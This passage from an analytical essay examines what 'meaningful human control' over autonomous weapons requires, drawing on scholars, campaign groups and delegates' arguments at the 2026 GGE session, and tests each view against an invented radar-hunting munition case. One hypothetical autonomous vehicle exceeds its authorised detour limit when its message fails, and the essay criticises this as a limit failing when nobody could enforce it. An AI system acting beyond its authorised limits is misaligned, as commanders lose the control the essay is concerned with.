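Such a directive would help with tracing, since it names a person who has studied the weapon and signed for it. Devitt says the commander who signs must decide freely, with all the relevant facts, and must be able to reason about probabilities and hypothetical cases. A commander who acts on partial information or gives in to automation bias can't take responsibility in the required sense. Devitt argues only that if using a weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification, and does not recommend any particular weapon.

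The main objection also comes from medicine. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives have failed to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change rapidly, and it is extremely hard to discuss all the possibilities beforehand. War is similarly unpredictable. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine won't revise what they agreed.

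That makes the machine more predictable, but not its surroundings. The analogy is also weaker than Devitt allows. A doctor or relative at the bedside can interpret a care directive and see when it does not fit the situation, but nobody is there to interpret the munition's instructions. Patients also accept risks for themselves, whereas the munition puts people who live near the radar at risk without their agreement.

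### Command in place of control

Armies have also long let subordinates use their initiative when events overtake their orders. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adopt Devitt's phrase and want the idea to replace meaningful human control. Their model is mission command, which dates back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out how to do the job. While Devitt's directive sets out authorised actions in detail, Hepworth and colleagues would have the machine work from the commander's intent, and even divide a mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

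They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator oversees a system directly and can intervene. They argue that in war, such control depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive. Armed forces already assign responsibility through command, so a commander who delegates a task to a machine would remain accountable for it.

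Their example is a fictional unmanned vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. The track is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

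Hepworth and colleagues compare this to what a good human subordinate would do, and with a wounded soldier on board it is hard to disagree. But the limit failed just when nobody could enforce it. A weapon built on the same principle might leave its permitted area to pursue a radar because its mission was to destroy that radar, and approval afterwards could not undo the strike. The Geneva drafts' ban on weapons changing their own mission parameters is meant to prevent this.

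Their approach would also have designers shape the machine's choices, through constraints and preferences that match the commander's, instead of trying to predict what it will do. They say prediction may not always be possible. Shaping its choices may be enough for a transport vehicle, but the user of a weapon has to anticipate its effects to judge whether an attack is lawful.

They concede that one principle of mission command, mutual trust, does not carry over to machines, and they replace it with the commander's confidence in the machine's performance within certified limits. An army can also punish a soldier who exceeds orders without good reason, but it has no equivalent sanction for a machine. The proposal depends on machines with more autonomy than today's, on ethical design, and on extensive communication between commander and machine. Much of that communication can happen before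 departure, but the vehicle in the story also needed it on the way.

### Limits that the weapon cannot change

Nathan Wood would have people make the decision by setting the limits. His article, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, appeared online on 24 November 2025 and is in the 2026 volume of *Ethics and Information Technology*. It is the most direct defence of nonphysical control among these accounts because it concerns weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch.

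Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the firing loop, in which the weapon executes them. Wood argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. There, they can limit the weapon's physical capabilities, for example by arming it with a single grenade, which can't bring down a large building. They can also choose where and when it operates and set its targeting parameters, such as the minimum confidence level, which sensors must agree and which markings rule out an attack.

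Suppose an anti-tank weapon relies on radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are unlikely to be. Adding a camera would make it usable in areas where military and civilian vehicles are more mixed. Requiring all the sensors to agree would make mistakes rarer, but tanks cause little vibration on soft ground, so the commander might have to switch off the vibration sensor there.

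Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending", because it carries out what a person decided. The opposite is a "will-offloading" system, and the typical example is software that recommends targets to people who come to defer to it. Wood would put the operator with the red box in this second category. Such operators have no meaningful control, even if a human makes every decision to strike. The commander with the anti-tank weapon, by contrast, had to think about the whole attack in advance.

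Wood assumes that states act in good faith and that users know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field and does not claim that every weapon under control is acceptable.

Even so, this idea of control may be too easy to satisfy. If the weapon hits a bulldozer after all, Wood holds that the commander was still in control because he knowingly took the risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a house from which enemies are firing. On this view, even someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. That example is hard to reconcile with the requirement that users be able to foresee the results.

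Wood's account also separates control over a weapon from control over its effects, and the ICRC asks for the latter. Wood would treat unpredictable effects as a possible breach of the rule of distinction, not as a loss of control, so existing law would have to provide most of the protection for civilians. Those who insist on direct human action deny that setting limits amounts to control.

Wood maintains that a delay between release and impact, however long, does not in itself undermine control, but accepts that users will probably need more extensive precautions as the delay grows. The formula for the changing scene gives a rough idea of how much more extensive. With λ at 0.1 per hour, a commander who wants to keep the chance of a relevant change below 1% can allow about six minutes of flight. To allow a six-hour search at the same risk, the commander would need a place where such changes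 happen less than once every 25 days on average. A radar station on an uninhabited island might qualify, but a farm road probably would not, even at night.

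## Why do some hold that only direct human action counts as control?

Wood's commander studies the ground, sets the limits and sends the anti-tank weapon off. Many critics of autonomous weapons deny that this is control, though they disagree about what would count. Holland Michel (2026) writes in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that for people "who call for a total ban", control means a human must keep a hand directly on the trigger. Holland Michel doesn't name anyone who holds that view, and campaigners ask for something less strict in their own papers.

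### A hand on the trigger, or a decision on each attack?

Taken literally, the trigger standard would count as control only what a person physically does to a weapon while it is firing or in flight. Anything people designed, programmed or decided beforehand would not count.

Human Rights Watch has campaigned for years to ban autonomous weapons, but it does not hold that only direct human action counts as control. Its *Making the Case* (2016) answers sixteen objections to a ban, including the claim that people can control a weapon well enough while designing and deploying it. The group replies that people must control the selection and engagement of targets "in individual attacks". An officer who picks a target and launches a missile at it from another country would meet that demand. The group even presents armed drones as an alternative to autonomous weapons, because a human still decides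 to fire, however far away. Human Rights Watch (2021) later described the campaign's aim as stopping weapons that select and attack targets "without any human intervention". That wording is even looser, since a single brief intervention could take a weapon outside the ban.

The campaign as a whole no longer asks for a ban on every weapon it calls autonomous. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the GGE, urged states to "reject the automation of killing" through prohibitions and positive obligations, and to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The positive obligations, which require keeping control, would be pointless if the campaign wanted to ban all autonomous weapons.

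Amoroso and Tamburrini set out a more detailed standard in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on military robots. They hold that a weapon is not under meaningful human control if it selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation. By this standard, nonphysical control alone is not enough. But they make exceptions for some defensive systems, which a person would only have to supervise.

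Noel Sharkey, whose scale of human roles they adapted, also treats control as a matter of degree. His 2018 briefing for ICRAC concerns whether operators think carefully or react automatically, not what they do with their hands. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's 2012 argument that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Asaro's claim is about who must judge, and it doesn't specify how close that person has to be to the weapon.

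A few statements come closer to requiring direct human action. The Holy See wrote in 2015 that it is immoral to use a weapon whose behaviour people "cannot completely control". Taken literally, that standard would also make it immoral to fire an artillery shell in a crosswind. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus wants human agency "at the point of force delivery", to protect the freedom not to pull a trigger, push a button or throw a grenade. The law professors Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control, for their purposes, as a human in or on the loop during the engagement, and set aside everything people do before it. A supervisor who only watches a screen could still satisfy their definition.

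None of these people or groups holds the total version of this view. The strictest readings of "meaningful human control" tend to come from people who want to replace or relax it. For example, Hepworth and colleagues define it as requiring direct oversight, and they find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then limit their autonomy to meet the standard. The campaigners commonly demand that a person decide on each attack. Even this weaker demand excludes Wood's commander, who decides on a kind of target and leaves the weapon to find one.

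### Situations that nobody foresaw

The most practical argument for this demand concerns what programmers and commanders can know. As Human Rights Watch presents it, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack.
2. Programmers and commanders cannot foresee all those circumstances.
3. A program cannot exercise judgement in circumstances that its makers did not foresee.
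4. Therefore, a person must judge each attack when it happens.

Proportionality is the main example, because the military advantage of an attack changes with the battle. A bridge may be worth destroying at noon because an enemy column is about to cross it, but have little military value an hour later because the column took another road. Human Rights Watch therefore holds that deciding to deploy a weapon is not equivalent to deciding to attack. A commander who weighs proportionality at launch has to rely on the manufacturer's predictions of how the weapon will perform later. Distinction raises a similar problem when a soldier tries to surrender, because recognising the attempt may depend on tone of voice, facial expression or body language.

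Defenders of nonphysical control reply to the second premise by arguing that although people can't foresee everything that might happen in a city, they can foresee most of what might happen to a submarine in an empty stretch of ocean. Human Rights Watch answers with the history of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Their supporters used to say that armed forces could lawfully drop them on an isolated target in a desert, but armies then used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

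The example gives good reason to doubt that states will respect limits in wartime, but it doesn't show that a commander who does respect them lacks control. It supports a ban as a precaution, and a government that trusted its own armed forces could accept the example and still reject the standard.

The third premise is also weaker than it was in 2016, because AI has become much better at handling cases that nobody wrote a rule for. But this is only limited help to defenders of autonomous weapons, because commanders have more trouble anticipating what software will do if it can respond in ways its makers did not plan. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz describes this as a trade-off, since more open surroundings call for more complex systems, which people find harder to predict and understand.

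### Killing without a decision about the victim

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made a mistake. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, argues that the debate should consider dignity as well as the right to life, since computers might come to determine who lives and who dies. On this view, killing is so grave that someone who can understand the worth of a life must decide on it, and machines cannot understand this. If a weapon strikes a person for fitting a profile, no human has decided on that death, so the killing violates the victim's dignity even if it is lawful and accurate. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the victim has no chance to appeal to the humanity of someone on the other side.

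Many people seem to share the intuition. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people in 54 countries, in which 56% opposed developing and using autonomous weapons. The most common reason, given by 34% of all respondents, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. In a 2013 American survey, 68% of those with a view were opposed, as were 73% of active-duty military personnel. The international sample averaged fewer than twenty people per country, too few to reveal much about opinion in any one country. We also can't tell from these results whether respondents would have accepted a human decision made an hour before the strike.

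Shany and Shereshevsky are sympathetic to the conclusion but see a gap in the argument. People programmed the weapon and chose to deploy it, and it isn't clear how their decision differs morally from that of a soldier at the front, who may be firing at coordinates from a distant command centre. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it individually either, and the shell has no understanding of the value of life. A defender of the strict view can answer that the crew at least decided to attack the people in that trench, while the user of an autonomous weapon decided only on a description of what to attack. The difference is real but one of degree, and it shrinks if the description covers only a single camp for ten minutes.

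The dignity argument also doesn't apply to a weapon that shoots down a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini extend it to decisions about people's property, but it is hard to see why anyone must be able to appeal to an attacker's humanity before an empty vehicle is destroyed. Dignity much better supports Stop Killer Robots' narrower demand to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

### Who answers for the strike?

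Human Rights Watch also argues that responsibility disappears when nobody decides on the attack itself. A crime requires an act and a guilty state of mind, and a weapon has no state of mind. Neither its commander nor its programmer ordered the particular strike, and both may have been unable to foresee it. An unlawful strike may therefore leave nobody criminally liable. A human decision on each attack would connect a person to the harm.

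The group finds problems with each of the other ways it considers to hold somebody liable. Commanders are responsible for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a machine can't commit a crime in the full sense, nobody can punish it, and it may act too fast for a commander to stop it. In the United States, the government is presumptively immune from civil suits, and so are contractors who built a weapon to government specifications without deliberately misleading the armed forces. A compensation fund could pay victims without proof of a defect, but it would not establish that anyone had wronged them.

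Critics of a ban reply that it would be wrong to give up weapons that cause less harm just to make sure there is always a human to blame. Human Rights Watch answers that accountability deters future violations and gives victims redress. That is a fair answer because deterrence also reduces harm, though neither side shows by how much.

A more damaging objection is that the gap depends on what the commander could foresee. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who share the worry about accountability, note that recklessness can be enough for criminal responsibility. An officer who launches a poorly understood weapon over a town may well be reckless, even without having decided on any particular strike. Putting a person in front of a screen does not reliably close the gap either. The operator with the red box could say that the software misled them, while the software's makers could say that the operator made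 the final decision. A court might find both defences convincing.

### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky assume that autonomous weapons can follow the law as well as soldiers do, or better. They still object to these weapons, because a soldier can decide not to kill someone even when the law allows it. Their argument does not depend on machines making mistakes or people escaping blame.

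Their main illustration comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, as discussed in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but he held fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at fascists, and a man holding up his trousers was visibly a "fellow-creature". Heyns was also concerned about cases in which something holds a person back from a lawful attack.

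The argument has this structure:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to.
2. Human dignity in war depends partly on the possibility that someone will choose not to, whether out of pity, principle or whim.
3. An autonomous weapon carries out its instructions and cannot choose otherwise.
4. Therefore, a person must be able to intervene in each engagement.

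For Shany and Shereshevsky, the open possibility matters to both sides. The attacker remains more than a part in a machine, and the person under attack can hope that their death is not yet certain. Shany and Shereshevsky also fear a change in the scale of killing. Armies have never attacked every lawful target, and weapons that did so could use the maximum permissible force all the time.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has responded to arguments from compassion by saying that anyone who counts the lives soldiers spare must also count the civilians they kill on purpose. This objection largely doesn't apply to Shany and Shereshevsky, because they do not claim that human choice leads to fewer deaths. But they concede that if autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, this could outweigh the value of choice. They also accept that their argument would be weaker if engineers built weapons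 that sometimes held back as people do, although that restraint would still be programmed.

A commander can also show some restraint in advance. No one has to attack every lawful target, so a commander could exclude retreating troops, cap the number of strikes or decide not to use the weapon at all. But the commander can't choose to spare the man with the trousers, because nobody knew about him when the weapon was launched.

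But many people whom Shany and Shereshevsky would count as being in the loop could not have spared him either because, unlike Orwell, they could not have seen him. A pilot who bombs a compound through thick cloud is in the loop and free to refuse, but knows nothing about the people below that might prompt a refusal. If the aim is to leave room for mercy, requiring a person in the loop is not enough. The law would also have to require a clear view of the target, which would prohibit much of modern warfare.

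Human Rights Watch makes a political version of the argument that avoids this difficulty. Even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and a leader with autonomous weapons would not have to fear that. This version depends less on when people act than on how many must agree. The crew that launches a hundred munitions can still refuse, but a ruler needs far fewer loyal people to launch munitions than to police a city with rifles.

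### When the person at the controls is part of the machine

So far the strict side has assumed that a person in the loop can make a real choice. Shany and Shereshevsky rely on this assumption when they distinguish autonomous weapons from software that only recommends targets. Schwarz doubts it, and her 2021 argument uses Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, the same theory the Delft philosophers used to build their case for control at a distance. In her reading, people act as moral agents only if they see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the possible consequences of their actions, and decide by a process that is their own, free of undue influence. She argues that AI-based weapons erode these conditions even when a human approves every strike.

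One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let ground vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software searches the sensor data and lists "objects of interest" for the operator to choose from. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept this human role by default for any weapon.

Schwarz sees several pressures on that operator. Drawing on Sharkey's briefing, she writes that people reserve slow, deliberate reasoning for unusual cases and handle most things automatically, a habit that computers reinforce. When people reason automatically, they play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. The operator also knows too little about the system. A soldier who receives a dubious order usually knows something of the commander's training and prejudices, and can judge whether to challenge it. The operator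 has no such knowledge of the software, which frequent updates may change before the operator has learned how it tends to fail. Finally, fast systems leave no time to think. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Schwarz had already pointed to the Phalanx and another ship defence, SeaRAM, which both respond to threats within seconds.

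In the end, she is "doubtful" whether people can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision requires. She wants to keep the legal standard because she considers it a useful way to resist the drive for more autonomy, but she fears that soldiers will lose the skill of making moral decisions if machines leave them little to decide.

If Schwarz is right, a hand on the trigger is not enough for control, so her argument weakens the strict standard as well as the alternatives. Wood can use part of her argument, because deliberate reasoning takes time, and a commander who plans an attack the day before has more time than an operator who has two seconds to respond to a red box. This reply works only if the commander does the reasoning. A commander who accepts an area and a target profile from planning software is in much the same position as the operator, and a commander who does not understand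 the weapon's software lacks the knowledge that Schwarz requires, however long the planning takes.

### "Mindful" control and "meaningful" deliberation

Two proposals would change the standard to address operators who approve strikes without thinking. Holland Michel wants to replace "meaningful human control" with "mindful human control". He objects that "meaningful" is vague and also passive, since an armed force could satisfy it with a chain of command, a checklist and a kill switch that nobody uses.

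Under his standard, the user would have to be present, conscious and undistracted, and to think about the wider situation as well as what is on the screen. Users would also have to notice if they were too tired or stressed to decide well, if prejudice about a type of target was swaying them, or if they lacked the information they needed. The weapon's interface could help by making them stop and think. In his example, a user can't approve an autonomous attack on a target until they have checked through other sources that no civilians are nearby. After an incident, investigators would ask whether the user paid attention and whether they trusted or dismissed the AI uncritically.

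The operator with the red box would fail this test but meet a standard that only requires a human in the loop. But Holland Michel overstates how measurable mindfulness is. Investigators can determine how long someone looked at a screen and which sources they opened, but not whether they were thinking about the target. Operators could also learn to click through a mandatory check as automatically as they used to press the button.

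Speed is another difficulty. He writes that it is "impossible to rush a mindful act", which is a good reason to slow down many attacks but doesn't help a crew when a missile is a few seconds away. The crew could be mindful only earlier, when they decided to switch the system to automatic. His own example has a user approving "an autonomous attack", so his standard doesn't require a person to fire the weapon directly either. He accepts that it may be too late to change the terms diplomats use, and suggests using mindfulness to judge whether control is meaningful.

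Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has called for replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human deliberation", according to Holland Michel, which would require human reasoning in any decision to use force. An operator would have to weigh reasons for and against a strike, and approving a recommendation by reflex would not count. Holland Michel prefers to keep the word "control". A good reason to keep it is that a planning staff could deliberate for a week and then launch a weapon that nobody can stop. Unless the rule also specified when people must deliberate, it could permit the nonphysical control that the strict side rejects.

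Both proposals still rely on finding a better adjective. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic also finds calls for "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" too vague, but she wants a taxonomy of the purposes, types and targets of human involvement, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). A taxonomy would be less memorable than the word "mindful", but easier to turn into instructions for a crew.

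### The weapons that armed forces already have

Wood's main objection to the strict standard is that it would condemn weapons few people oppose. If control had to be direct and simultaneous with the strike, he argues, it would be inherently wrong to plant anti-tank mines, launch fire-and-forget missiles or even fire long-range artillery. The standard would also rule out missile defences, active protection systems that shield vehicles from incoming fire, and some defences against cyberattack, all of which may have to work faster than a person can. He calls this standard a "ban in disguise" and names Article 36 and Human Rights Watch among those who hold it.

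The call for a ban is barely disguised, since Human Rights Watch says openly that only a ban can guarantee meaningful control. The list of weapons is also too long. A gunner who fires a shell at a position, or a pilot who launches a homing missile at a particular aircraft, has decided on that attack. Neither can take the decision back, but the common demand is only that a human decide on each attack. Artillery and most homing missiles are counterexamples only to the stricter demand that a human control the weapon until it lands, which nobody seems to make.

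Wood also argues that if each warhead of a weapon that splits in the air makes a separate attack, the person who fired the weapon cannot have controlled all the attacks. But he notes that "attack" in international law can mean a larger concerted effort, and Roff and Moyes also allowed for several uses of force in one attack. His opponents can therefore say that the person controlled the attack as a whole, as long as they explain how large an attack may be.

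Missile defence is harder for the strict side, because nobody decides on each incoming missile. Its members give different answers:

- Human Rights Watch calls such systems "automatic" instead of autonomous. They carry out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, so they are more predictable, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would leave them alone.
- Amoroso and Tamburrini extend their exception for Iron Dome to the Phalanx and Germany's MANTIS. For attacks that require a split-second response, they suggest special displays, for instance with colours that indicate how closely an object resembles a known projectile.
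- Schwarz does not exempt them. For her, the Phalanx is evidence that speed has already made control very difficult.

Human Rights Watch's answer exempts these weapons from the ban but weakens the principle that only direct human action counts as control. If a pre-programmed gun is acceptable because its surroundings are simple and its behaviour is predictable, then people can sometimes control a weapon well enough through what they set up beforehand. Wood says much the same about his anti-tank weapon at night. The group also concedes that automation and autonomy are "different ends of the same spectrum", but it doesn't say where on that spectrum the ban would begin.

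Amoroso and Tamburrini keep the principle, but in a somewhat unrealistic form. They require a supervisor with a veto, yet admit that certain defensive functions may be too fast for a human to follow. A veto that nobody has time to use is close to the nominal control that campaigners wanted to prevent in 2013. Wood adds that many missile defences and active protection systems run without anyone in or on the loop, and the exception would not cover those.

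Anti-tank mines are the most awkward case for those who want a human decision on each attack. A mine meets only part of the test that Human Rights Watch applies to missile defence. Its mechanism is as automatic as a weapon's can be, since it simply explodes when a heavy enough vehicle passes over it, but a road is not a structured environment, and the vehicle may be a bus. Nobody decides on the attack or can call it off, and the driver has no chance of mercy. Someone who accepts the arguments for a human decision should therefore object to anti-tank mines at least as strongly as to a radar-hunting munition, which usually finds a military target and stays in the air for only a few hours.

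## Is a decision made before launch enough?

Someone who lays a mine decides once and has no say in what it later hits. On 1 September 2026, the second day of the GGE's final session, delegates spent much of the day arguing over whether a similar arrangement is acceptable for weapons that search for their targets. The argument centred on one paragraph of the draft report.

Most participants in the dispute had already accepted that people can control a weapon indirectly, through what they set up beforehand. They disagreed about whether people must also keep some power over the weapon after launch.

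An invented case shows what each position would mean in practice. At 1 a.m., a commander launches a munition to search 50 km² for one type of air-defence radar for up to three hours. Surveillance shows no civilians in the area, and the launch is lawful. At 2 a.m., shelling drives several hundred people out of a nearby town, and they stop for the night around a farm where one of the radars stands. The radar is still a military objective, but a strike on it would now kill far too many civilians to be proportionate. The munition comes in two versions, only one of which has a radio link that lets its crew call it off.

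### The chair's proviso

The July draft required human judgement and control, but added that this did not imply constant direct human control. In August, in den Bosch suggested replacing that qualification with a statement that humans exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the weapon's use will comply with IHL.

He told delegates that the proviso restricted indirect control, allowing it only if people had determined that using the weapon would be lawful. He had deliberately avoided verbs such as "must" and "should". According to the United Nations transcript, he also presented the new sentence as half of a package. The other half changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", and the new sentence was meant to make up for separating "human" from "control".

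Both versions of the munition would be acceptable under this sentence. The commander considered the likely effects at one o'clock and reached an honest and correct conclusion, and the sentence does not require anyone to reconsider it at two o'clock.

Several delegations noticed the problem. New Zealand said the sentence could suggest that a finding of legality was enough, and wanted it to say that people would use the weapon in compliance with the law. Pakistan objected to phrasing the finding as a proviso, which states when a requirement has been met, because the finding could then become a substitute for control instead of the reason for it. A state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon. Austria rejected any wording that implied a single advance authorisation would be enough.

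Other states thought the proviso was too strict. Israel feared that the proviso would require a human determination for each specific use, and thought this would contradict the idea of indirect control. It proposed saying only that the use must comply with IHL, without specifying how. The United States agreed that the law requires people to make certain judgements in good faith, using the information they have at the time. But it denied that the law requires a specific determination of compliance, and said that making one was not always practical.

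Israel's version would probably be weaker in practice, although it sounds stricter in the case of the farm because it concerns what happens instead of what somebody decided. The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably expect, so the launch would still be lawful, but the paragraph would no longer require anyone to have considered whether it was. The American objection is hard to apply to this case, since a commander can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage without reaching some conclusion about whether the attack is lawful.

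Russia wanted to delete the middle of the sentence because it did not think IHL made forecasting the consequences a binding part of control. It also asked who would decide afterwards whether a commander had forecast them correctly. Ukraine described a possible answer that afternoon, though not in direct reply to Russia. International criminal courts already judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have anticipated, a standard Ukraine traced to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

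### Why the order of the nouns mattered

The United States supported the new order because the group had never agreed on the term "human control". It argued that weapons have had automated measures of control for decades, and that these measures carry out human judgements about what the law requires. Israel was concerned that "human judgement and control", as a single concept, strongly suggested that people control the weapon throughout its operation. It held that people can also exercise judgement by designing the system, setting its parameters, planning the mission and activating the weapon, without supervising it continuously afterwards.

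Opponents of the change feared that it would let states count a machine's own functions as control. Portugal said the new word order could permit control without a human in the loop. Egypt warned that a weapon might be considered compliant because of its technical mechanisms alone, with human judgement treated as an afterthought. It preferred to admit that the group needed more time rather than adopt a text without a safeguard against this. Human Rights Watch asked delegates to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgement".

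Pakistan gave the most practical argument for the old word order. It argued that people set the area, duration and target profile and can still deactivate the weapon, so it saw no reason to describe only the judgement as human, and not the control. It also thought judgement should come first, because people have to work out what the law requires before they can make a weapon comply. Japan accepted the new order but agreed that judgement comes before control. China, which often resists restrictions in these talks, supported returning to the original wording, so the division did not simply follow the usual alliances.

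The order of the words makes little difference for the munition with no link. A person chose its three-hour limit, so the limit is a human measure under either wording. But suppose a third version has a camera and software that makes it turn away when it detects a crowd. Under "control and human judgement", a state could count the software itself as control. Under the old wording, it would have to explain how a person exercised control through the software. That is easy if an engineer wrote a fixed rule to turn away from any group of more than five people, but much harder if the software learned from examples what a civilian looks like and nobody can say exactly what it will recognise.

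Czechia supported indirect control but set a limit on it. It said machines may identify and classify objects, but people must judge when a weapon may lawfully attack a category of target. With the third version of the munition, people would therefore have to decide before launch how many civilians near a radar should rule out a strike. The camera could then check whether that many were present.

Many delegations said they could accept the new word order as part of a package. Spain, Italy and Bulgaria would do so if the text kept the second sentence, which said that human beings exercise the control. Peru was flexible about terminology but would not accept wording that suggested the system could exercise the control itself. Because "human" no longer came directly before "control", the second sentence's description of the human role mattered much more.

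### Ireland's alternative

Ireland's delegate read out another version of the paragraph, which kept the new order of the nouns and restored the statement that constant direct human control was unnecessary. Under this version, people could exercise control directly or indirectly. Either way, they would have to retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects would comply with IHL in the circumstances of its use, and the capacity to give effect to that judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

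Ireland's main concern was the time between a person's decision and the use of force. It argued that a single decision made before activation becomes less meaningful the longer the weapon operates. The clause was meant to prevent that decision from replacing human judgement indefinitely. Ireland also wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which it considered one of the few concrete limits on how long a weapon could operate on old decisions. It insisted that it was not demanding constant control and that existing state practice already met the standard.

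In the farm case, Ireland's clause distinguishes between the two versions of the munition. The crew with a radio link can stop the strike if they learn about the families in time. The crew without one may receive a report at ten past two and change their judgement, but they can't act on it. They may then have to wait up to an hour and fifty minutes, hoping that the radar stays off.

Panama, Brazil, Colombia and Pakistan favoured the proposal, and Mexico and Belgium were willing to accept the reversed order of the nouns if Ireland's wording was included. Switzerland was willing to study the proposal and said that control in any form had to ensure that human judgement affected how the system operated. South Korea wanted to concentrate on the chair's text, partly because it needed time to understand the new idea of "retaining" judgement and capacity.

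Sri Lanka went further than Ireland. It called "indirect" a legal loophole that would let machines carry out attacks without active real-time supervision. On that view, the commander should not have launched the munition without a link, even if no civilians had arrived. But Sri Lanka said it understood the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts to bridge the gap. It was unusual in objecting to indirect control itself. Stop Killer Robots, for instance, accepted that control need not be constant or direct, as long as people exercised it.

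### Air defence and the point of no return

Singapore was among the most direct critics of Ireland's clause. It said that a capacity to act throughout the weapon's operation would amount to constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and would be impossible to put into practice. When missiles are seconds away from an air-defence system, a person is unlikely to be able to understand the situation and intervene meaningfully.

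The conceptual part of this objection is weak. Under the American definition, a weapon that an operator can override is still autonomous, so the ability to intervene doesn't contradict autonomy. A commander who can stop a weapon also doesn't have to intervene constantly.

The practical part is stronger but applies to a different situation. In the farm case, the munition may keep searching for up to two hours after the shelling starts, so a crew with a radio link may well have time to react. An air-defence crew can't reconsider during the few seconds of an interception, but it may leave the system in automatic mode all night, and it can turn that mode off before a diverted airliner arrives. Ireland's clause referred to the operation of the system, not to each engagement, so turning off automatic mode might have satisfied it. But the words "throughout the operation" do not make that clear,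 and if they require the crew to be able to stop every interception, the crew can't comply.

Norway supported the Irish approach but suggested a narrower reading. Under this reading, if the law requires a person to make a judgement at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the system then. The air-defence crew would not have to reconsider each interception if the law did not require a new judgement during those seconds. But the munition's commander would have to be able to act on the news about the families, because it would change the legal assessment.

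Germany liked most of Ireland's proposal and considered it simpler than the chair's sentence. But Germany wanted to remove "throughout the operation of the system", because the phrase could imply the constant oversight that the previous sentence of the draft text had ruled out. Without the phrase, people would still have to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement, but for no specified period. A state could then argue that the commander had given full effect to the judgement by choosing the area and setting the timer. The munition without a link might therefore satisfy the shorter version, which is partly why that version would be easier to accept.

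Finland also wanted to remove the phrase. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, it pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people can no longer abort the attack. This is a good objection to a literal reading of Ireland's text, because even the munition with a radio link reaches a point in its final dive when a new order would arrive too late.

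Finland added that an autonomous weapon's own software could abort an attack at any point in the authorised operation. This favours the version with a camera, which might turn away from the farm after the crew could no longer stop it, or when nobody had told the crew about the families. For the people at the farm, that could be the best of the three versions. But it protects them only if the camera can see them in the dark and the software recognises them, whereas a crew with a link could also act on a telephone call from the town. A commander who wanted both protections would need the link as well as the camera.

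### Is constant care enough?

Norway based its argument on the existing duty under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to take constant care to spare civilians. The article also requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. Norway concluded that a determination before activation may be enough in some cases but not in all, because people have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. It proposed amending Ireland's paragraph to state that the capacity to give effect to a judgement covers reassessment.

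The argument fits the farm example well. Once a report about the families reaches the commander, the commander has a duty to cancel the attack, and only the version with a link makes that possible. The chair's proviso refers to the determination at one o'clock, while Article 57 also covers what people learn later.

However, the duty to cancel depends on the change becoming apparent to someone, so a commander who launches the munition and then stops looking at the area may seem to have no such duty. The duty of constant care should prevent this, because a commander who deliberately avoids new information is hardly taking care. How much effort the commander must make to stay informed is debatable. Norway's addition would have required a capacity to respond to changing circumstances, but it did not expressly require anyone to watch for them.

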